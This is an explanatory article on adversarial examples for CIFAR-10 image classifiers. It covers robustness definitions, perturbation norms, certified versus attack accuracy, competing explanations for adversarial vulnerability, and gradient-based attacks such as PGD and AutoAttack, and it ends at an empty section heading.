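# Adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 image classifiers and the formal search for them

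## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness on CIFAR-10 measured?

An adversarial example is an input that a trained classifier labels wrongly, although it is close to an input the same classifier labels correctly. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows four pairs of small photographs of automobiles. A neural network labels the first photograph in each pair correctly. The second is a copy altered by an automated search tool. A person would still call each copy a car, but the network labels the four copies as a bird, a frog, an airplane and a horse. The changes do not affect what the picture shows, but they can be visible. Huang and colleagues describe the ones their tool makes to images of this kind as recognisable to a human.

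One way to find out whether an image has such a copy is to attack the classifier, which means searching for a small change that flips the label. A successful search settles the question, but a failed one does not, because a better search might still succeed. Formal verification, a family of mathematical methods for proving that hardware or software meets a specification, can prove that no change within a stated limit flips the label. Much of the research on both approaches uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour photographs.

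### Images, scores and the margin

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created it as a labelled subset of the larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test images from each class. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks, so a network that labels a sedan a truck is clearly wrong.

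Each CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1.

The classifier uses the 3,072 numbers to compute a score for each of the ten classes, and its label is the class with the highest score. Most of the networks that researchers verify compute these scores in layers that alternate two operations. The first multiplies the incoming values by trained weights, sums them and adds a constant. The second applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each result, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear instead of a single linear formula, and its slope changes wherever a ReLU switches between outputting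 zero and passing its input through. The network used for the automobile pictures has 1,250,858 trained parameters and also includes several other kinds of layer.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a photograph of a car gets 7.1 for automobile, 5.8 for truck, 2.4 for bird and lower scores for everything else. The margin is 1.3, the difference between automobile and truck. If the margin falls below zero, the classifier picks a wrong class. Many verifiers work with nine separate differences, one for each wrong class, and the margin is the smallest of these. For instance, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) poses the problem as minimizing the correct class's score minus the score of one chosen wrong class.

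### Norms and budgets

A norm measures how close an altered image is to the original by reducing the 3,072 differences between their values to a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest difference. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verification methods, describes other norms, such as a count of the altered values, but notes that ℓ∞ is widely used in robustness verification. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that the experimenter allows.

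An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values in an image move at the same time, each by up to eight steps in either direction on the 0 to 255 scale. Even a budget of 2/255, which allows two steps, leaves five possible settings for each value (fewer near the ends of the scale). That gives about 10^2147 different images around a single photograph, far too many to test one by one.

The usual ℓ2 budget in verification, 36/255, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image. An attacker can move one value by 36 steps, or move every value by about 0.65 of a step, which is too small a change for whole-number pixel values to represent. The budgets 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 36/255 in ℓ2 allow different sets of images, and neither set contains the other, so a proof for one budget does not carry over to the other. Moving a single value by 36 steps breaks the ℓ∞ limit, while moving all 3,072 values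 by two steps gives a Euclidean length of about 111/255, three times the ℓ2 limit.

The number 36 has a slightly odd origin. Wong and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 budget whose set of allowed images had roughly the same volume as the set for 2/255 in ℓ∞, and they used the approximation

$$\epsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\;\epsilon_\infty,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The formula gives 36/255 only if $d$ is 1,024, the number of pixels. With the 3,072 values that the network actually receives it gives about 63/255. The budget is best read as a convention that made later results comparable.

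*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 perturbation limits at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. It says that researchers chose such limits so that the true label should stay the same. However, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors can pick out the altered images almost perfectly.

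### Robustness at one image

With a norm and a budget in hand, the definition is short. Let $x$ be an image with values between 0 and 1, $y$ its correct class, and $f_j(x)$ the score of class $j$. The margin at any image $x'$ is

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x').$$

The classifier is robust at $x$, for norm $p$ and budget $\epsilon$, if

$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in [0,1]^{3072} \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

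Because the definition covers every image in the neighbourhood, one adversarial example among the 10^2147 images is enough to make the classifier non-robust at that photograph, however rare such examples may be. The definition is also local, so robustness around one photograph does not imply robustness around another in the test set. Robustness at 8/255 implies robustness at 2/255 for the same image and norm, since the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

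Equivalently, the smallest margin over the allowed set must be positive. Checking robustness is therefore an optimisation problem, and one can bound the smallest margin from above or below. The margin at any particular $x'$ in the set is an upper bound, and if it is negative, $x'$ is an adversarial example. A proof that the smallest margin is at least some positive number is called a certificate, and it rules out adversarial examples without checking each image individually.

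Definitions differ on which label the label of $x'$ is compared with. Huang and colleagues, like Meng and colleagues, use the label that the network itself gives to $x$, even if that label is wrong. A network that calls a car a frog, and does the same for every nearby image, therefore counts as robust at that image. The accuracy figures below exclude such cases because they count only images that the classifier labels correctly to begin with.

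### Clean, attack and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers can score very high on this measure, and a reference model used in *VanillaBench* (2026) reaches 99.44%. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is robust. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method can solve every case without becoming impractically slow as the problem grows. Researchers therefore usually report a lower bound, an upper bound, or both.

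Attack accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that a stated set of attacks fails to flip. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attacks may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that a verifier proves no perturbation within the budget can flip. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because the verifier may fail to prove that a robust image is robust. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), an image counts as certified only when the lower bounds on the differences between the correct class's score and each of the other nine scores are all positive.

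An invented test with 100 images shows how the figures fit together.

| Outcome at the chosen budget | Images |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled before any change | 10 |
| Labelled correctly, but an attack flips the label | 25 |
| Labelled correctly, no attack succeeds and no verifier finds a proof | 15 |
| Labelled correctly and certified | 50 |

Clean accuracy here is 90%, attack accuracy is 65% and certified accuracy is 50%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 65%, with 15 images undecided. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and better proofs could raise the lower one. A complete verifier, which given enough time returns either a counterexample or a proof for every query, could close the gap. If it found adversarial examples for five of the undecided images and proved the other ten robust, both figures would be 60%.

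The upper figure can fall when a stronger attack is found, as the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows. The top-ranked model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% attack accuracy. The second-ranked model had 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard set of four attacks, but an attack adapted to that model's unusual design lowered the figure to 73.10%. The model was the same in both tests, so AutoAttack had overestimated its robustness.

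Certified accuracy, the lower figure, can instead underestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues warn that certified methods often do so significantly, especially when the network wasn't trained for certification, and they leave lower bounds out of their benchmark for that reason. A low certified accuracy can mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier's bounds are loose, and readers can't tell which from that number alone. Reporting both figures helps. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy for its networks, and notes that AutoAttack accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy.

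### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the change to an image with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Solving this exactly was too hard, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and sample they studied, they produced a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Their images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet (a large photo collection) and YouTube, not from CIFAR-10.

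In their experiments on the digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, left them hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero, so the size of a change evidently does not explain the effect by itself.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the subject from computer security. Their paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, describes an attacker who alters a malicious file until a detector accepts it as harmless. The attacker lowers the detector's score by following its gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, while keeping the altered file within a fixed maximum distance of the original. They tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files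 and on handwritten digits. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library, includes a version of the digit experiment in which gradient steps alter a handwritten 3 until a simple linear classifier labels it a 7. Today's CIFAR-10 evaluations also fix a maximum distance in advance, whereas Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that flips a label.

Papers differ on who discovered adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) says Szegedy and colleagues were the first to observe them empirically, while *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) says Biggio's group observed them independently. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to any history that begins with deep networks. They cite work from 2004 and soon after in which a few well-chosen changes to a spam email got it past a linear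 filter and left the message readable.

### Why verification settled on CIFAR-10

MNIST was the obvious first test for verifiers. Its images are grey and 28 by 28 pixels, so a network takes 784 inputs, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10, as in the paired experiments of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). But MNIST soon became too easy to separate good methods from better ones. In 2018 Wong and colleagues trained a network for which they could prove that at most 3.1% of MNIST test images were mislabelled or could have their label changed within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figure was 36.4%, even though the budget was only 2/255, about a thirteenth as large.

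ImageNet lies at the other extreme. Huang and colleagues' ImageNet network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values, and has about 138 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as their CIFAR-10 network. Exact verification methods have to reason about combinations of cases, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Wong and colleagues gave this as the reason such methods had not scaled to large models, and their own method, which needs less computation, did not scale to ImageNet either. On CIFAR-10, researchers can build networks small enough to try exact methods on, while the task is still hard enough for the results to differ.

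*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that findings on low-resolution images such as those in CIFAR-10 do not generalise well to larger images. The convention has held, however, and in June 2026 *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested its networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 2/255 and 8/255.

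## Why can a change too small to notice flip the label?

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that slightly changing many input values at once is enough to produce adversarial examples if the network responds to small changes roughly linearly.

Suppose that the margin between the correct class and one rival is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$. Changing each input by $\eta_i$ changes the margin by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. An attacker who can move each input by at most $\epsilon$ lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Every term then reduces the margin, which falls by

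$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, the fall is about 4.8. The car photograph in the earlier example had a margin of 1.3, so it would get a wrong label. At 2/255 the fall is 1.2, and the car would just keep its label.

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the change in the margin averages zero with a standard deviation of $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.09. An aligned change moves the margin √3072, or about 55, times as far as a typical random change that moves every pixel value by the same amount. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw on handwritten digits, where heavy random noise did less harm than a far smaller adversarial change.

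Researchers had earlier speculated that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was to blame. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, and that designers choose components such as ReLUs because nearly linear behaviour makes networks easier to train. They then took one step in the direction given by the linear formula, which is the sign of the gradient. A convolutional network mislabelled 87.15% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The budget was 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with 8/255. On MNIST, training with random noise barely helped. The network still mislabelled 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

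Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object to the linear explanation because some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers are no more robust. The explanation also takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training produces such sensitive ones. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

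### Is high dimension to blame?

The linear formula grows with the number of inputs, so larger images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which reduces the number of inputs but keeps the content. Across several kinds of network, attacks on higher-resolution images needed less distortion to reach the same success rate.

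Some theorists have gone further and argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for images spread over the cube $[0,1]^n$. Take any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. An image from that class is either mislabelled already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

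$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If images filled the cube evenly, $U$ would be 1, and at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 the bound would be about 85%. Real photographs fill almost none of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that image classes occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the space as resolution grows. $U$ then becomes enormous, the bound drops below zero, and the theorem no longer implies anything about real images. A robust classifier may exist after all, even though attacks do get easier in practice.

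Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of image space that a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class at least 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, while natural images of one class varied in about 10. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction of image space, every dog image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

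The correlation is suggestive, but the sampling method may produce part of it. The starting noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, and the search stops once it reaches the confidence threshold. On a fragile network, the search reaches the threshold after a tiny move, so the samples still look like noise and are measured as high-dimensional.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed change:

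$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A fragile feature is useful but fails this stricter condition. Training that rewards only accuracy does not penalize a classifier for using such features, even if people cannot see them.

Their main CIFAR-10 experiment tests whether adversarial changes carry information that is useful on ordinary images:

1. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way.
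2. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by moving one place down the class list, so that every dog had the target "frog".
3. They perturbed the image until the network gave it the target label. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed set. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, equivalent to moving every value by about 2.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.
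4. They relabelled the image with the target class. A person would see a dog wrongly labelled "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The new network reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images. The result with shifted targets is stronger evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible dogs would call test dogs frogs, and only 16.2% of this network's answers followed the shifted labels. It had evidently learned something about real frogs from perturbations that people could hardly see.

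In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations had also slightly strengthened robust features. A linear model that used only provably robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-target images, so robust features explain part of the 63.3%. The same kind of model scored only 6.81% after training on the shifted images, and Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly drive most of the accuracy from that set.

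Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it also did well on the original test set. Wallace considers the earlier experiment one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept the comparison. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network trained on that mistake still learns a real association between green and frogs. They argue that a network can learn from errors only if the errors reflect features that work on ordinary images.

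Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples by pushing the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten separately trained networks towards the right one. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but a network trained on the relabelled images failed on ordinary ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments.

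| Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Target class | Trained on standard PGD examples | Trained on Nakkiran-style examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | random | 63.3% | – |
| Ilyas and colleagues | shifted | 43.7% | – |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ attack | shifted | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 attack | shifted | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues | random | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Crawford and colleagues | shifted | 33.4% | 7.8% |

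Nakkiran calls these examples "bugs", meaning quirks of one trained network that do not reflect the data. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed that fixing the bugs would not remove the problem, not that all adversarial examples come from features.

How common each kind is depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues measured how much adversarial examples for one network changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starting points. They compared this change with the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. At 1/255, 64.3% of successful examples caused less than a tenth of that difference and so counted as bugs. The share was 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The usual verification budget of 2/255 is therefore in a range where both kinds are common, and a certificate has to rule out both.

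Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set in which only the features used by a robust network were informative. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had 21.85% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero after ordinary training on the original images. Adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the images during training, reached 70.90%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in any general sense. According to Crawford and colleagues, it interpreted the remaining gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Their own explanation is that the network still learned fragile features, because a network can build them from images meant to contain only robust ones.

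### Does robustness need more data, or cost accuracy?

Sensitive weights can also come from having too few training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a simple two-class model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each "image" is a class centre, $+\theta$ or $-\theta$, plus Gaussian noise in each of $d$ coordinates. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error. To keep the error that low under ℓ∞ attacks of size $\epsilon$, the same method needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, once $\epsilon$ is above a small threshold.

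This number comes from the linear arithmetic. Averaging $n$ examples gives the true weights plus an error of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ in each. On an ordinary image, the noise is independent of these errors, so their effects mostly cancel. An attacker can align the perturbation with the errors, which shifts the score by about $\epsilon d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. The real signal contributes about $d$, so it outweighs this shift only if $n$ exceeds roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any method's expected error under attack is close to that of guessing.

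For CIFAR-10, √d is again about 55, but the theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it doesn't imply that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times as many images. The data requirement also depends on the distribution, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports. When every coordinate is either −1 or +1, rounding each input to the nearer value removes the extra data requirement. Unlike colour photographs, MNIST digits are close to this case because they are mostly pure black and white.

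On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the training images even under attack, but it correctly labelled only 47% of attacked test images. That 47% was the best published result in 2018, and later networks have far surpassed it. Ilyas and colleagues see no conflict between their own account and the gap between training and test results, because a learner that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each image and so needs more images.

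An adversarially trained classifier may also be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83% in Ilyas and colleagues' tests, and from 94.1% to 87.8% in Crawford and colleagues'. If fragile features help to classify ordinary photographs, a classifier that gives them up should lose some accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 figures measure how much accuracy is lost with current methods of training for robustness, but they do not show that the loss is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, although standard training finds a fragile one. Nakkiran gives a similar example with nearly all-black and all-white images, where a simple linear classifier resists any change of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. After a network was trained on 10,000 such images, a tenth of them with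 wrong labels, changes of at most 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Fitting the wrong labels had made the network fragile, so in this example better training would bring robustness without reducing accuracy. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues even found that adversarial training reduced the ordinary test error, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

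### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 outputs has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, superposition works when features are sparse (few are active at once), because the nonlinear part of a network can then suppress the small amount of interference.

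An attacker can make the interference large. If the stored vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, then reading out feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, v_j^\top v_i .$$

On ordinary images, most of the $a_i$ are zero. An attacker can change many of them slightly, each in the direction that increases the sum, and these small changes add up as pixel changes do in the linear account.

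Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could separate a layer's outputs into individual features. The separation worked better for robust networks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this reduction to fragile features, reporting that adversarially trained models drop more features than ordinary ones and that the dropped features have more interference on average than those that remain.

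In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) placed a narrow layer just before the ten class scores of a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the other eight scores. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a layer of width two and 0.16 with a layer of width ten, which is wide enough for every class to have its own direction.

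That second figure limits what interference between classes can explain on CIFAR-10. Standard networks usually have hundreds of dimensions before the final scores to represent only ten classes, yet Crawford and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 0.7% accuracy at 8/255. Features in earlier layers may also interfere, and strong regularisation can reduce a wide layer to a few effective dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues found high correlations in that case too, and they conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

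### Why do adversarial examples transfer?

An adversarial example made for one network often fools a separately trained one, even one with a different architecture. In Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 tests, standard ℓ∞ examples made a newly trained network give the attacker's chosen label 52.1% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation of this transfer, which was linearity, but the sum $\epsilon m n$ is not enough by itself, because the same change works on two networks only if training has given them similar weights.

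The fragile-features account can explain that similarity, because networks trained on the same kind of data should find the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with their ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. Nakkiran's specially built examples transferred only 0.8% of the time, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing. Engstrom and colleagues count this as further support.

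If superposition causes adversarial examples, attacks should transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in toy networks by varying how often features occurred together in the training data. With independent features, each network learned its own arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the features raised the rate to 33%, and a pattern of correlations across all the features made the arrangements nearly identical and raised it to 98%. Too little data can also produce transfer, because the single perturbation per class in Schmidt and colleagues' proof works against whatever classifier the learner produces. High dimension alone gives less reason to expect transfer, because the regions that two networks misclassify near an image can lie in different directions.

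### Which explanations can be true together?

The linear account is compatible with all the others because it explains how small changes add up, not why the weights are sensitive to them. The fragile-feature and data-shortage explanations are also compatible with each other, as Ilyas and colleagues argue. The evidence is against any claim that adversarial examples are all features or all bugs, since CIFAR-10 networks have both. It also weakens the inevitability theorem as an explanation for real photographs, which do not meet the theorem's assumptions.

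The sharpest remaining disagreement is between fragile features and the strong form of superposition, which Gorton and Lewis consider a possible primary cause. Ilyas and colleagues hold that the data and the chosen norm make a feature fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. If the fragile-features account is right, a network with room to store every feature separately should still be vulnerable, because fragile features would still improve its accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, most of the vulnerability should disappear in such a network.

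In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the layer was as wide as the number of classes. But in that task, any change that altered the wide network's answer also altered the correct answer, so there were no fragile features to exploit. A decisive test would have to control superposition in a network trained on real images, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

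## How do gradient attacks find adversarial examples, and what does their failure show?

An attacker with a copy of a network can compute the gradient of its scores, which measures how sensitive they are to each of the 3,072 input values. One forward pass gives the scores, and one backward pass gives the gradient. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers use the gradient to decide how to change the image, then check whether the predicted label has changed.

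### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. It tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is the quantity that ordinary training reduces:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x), \qquad p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The attack treats the loss as linear, moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it, and clips the result to the valid range:

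$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all the values, so the attacker instead takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient itself, which changes the most influential values most.

A full-size step works poorly if the slope changes along the way, as it does whenever a ReLU switches. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the ℓ∞ version as

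$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces an image outside the allowed set with the nearest one inside it. For ℓ∞, the projection treats each value separately. At a budget of 8/255, a pixel value stored as 120 has to stay between 112 and 128, so if a step takes it to 130, the projection puts it back at 128. A value stored as 3 has to stay between 0 and 11, because there is no negative brightness. For ℓ2, the projection shrinks the whole change whenever it has grown longer than $\epsilon$.

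Huang, Chen and Lin use ten steps of 2/255 during training. Four steps can move a pixel value from its original setting to the edge of the budget, and the other six let the attack move it back if the best direction changes.

PGD usually begins at a random point in the allowed set. Different starting points can lead to different results, so evaluators often repeat the attack and count an image as flipped if any run succeeds. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for instance, uses five restarts and up to 100 steps.

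### The smallest change that works

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2016 attack has no fixed budget. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the nearest image with a wrong label. In the form that accepts any wrong label, their ℓ2 attack solves

$$\min_w \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(m(x'),\,0\big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1),$$

where $m$ is the margin. While the label is still correct, the second term pushes the margin down. Once the label flips, that term is zero and only the distance remains to be reduced. The attack tries several values of $c$ to find the one that gives the closest flip. It needs no projection, because $\tanh w$ always lies between −1 and 1 and so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

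The attack returns a distance, which the evaluator then compares with the budget. If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.4, the classifier is not robust at a budget of 0.5. If the closest one it finds is at 0.6, robustness at that budget remains unknown, since a closer one may exist.

Using the margin instead of cross-entropy keeps the attack working when a network's scores are simply scaled up. The car photograph has a margin of 1.3, and the network gives "automobile" a probability of roughly three quarters. Multiplying the weights and constants of the last layer by 100 makes every score 100 times as large, but the network gives every image the same label as before and is exactly as fragile. The margin becomes 130, and the probability of "automobile" differs from 1 by about $e^{-130}$, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero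 too, and PGD stays where it started. The gradient of the margin is 100 times as large and has the same signs.

A published defence called defensive distillation had much the same effect. It reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time.

### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would not have to tune attacks by hand. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for each attack separately.

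| Attack | What it optimises | How it searches and stays in budget |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | Cross-entropy loss | PGD with momentum; cuts the step size when progress stalls; projects after each step |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | A ratio of score differences, for one wrong class at a time | As above |
| FAB, targeted | Distance from the original image | Steps to the estimated boundary between two classes; success counts only within the budget |
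| Square | Margin | Uses no gradient; changes random square patches by up to ε and keeps changes that help |

The ratio in the targeted attack is a variant of

$$-\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)},$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the car, this is −1.3/4.7, or about −0.28, and it stays at −0.28 after someone multiplies all the scores by 100.

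FAB treats the margin as linear around the current image. The ℓ∞ distance to the nearest point where the margin reaches zero is then $m(x)/\|\nabla m(x)\|_1$, the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the linear formula from the previous section, solved for the budget.

The four attacks can give very different results on the same network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tested a face classifier trained with a privacy defence, at a budget of about 8/255. Square left 88.8% of the images correctly labelled, so the network would have seemed robust if Square had been the only attack used. FAB left 16.9% correctly labelled, and each version of Auto-PGD left 0.9%. The network mislabelled every image under at least one of the four attacks.

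### What a failed attack leaves open

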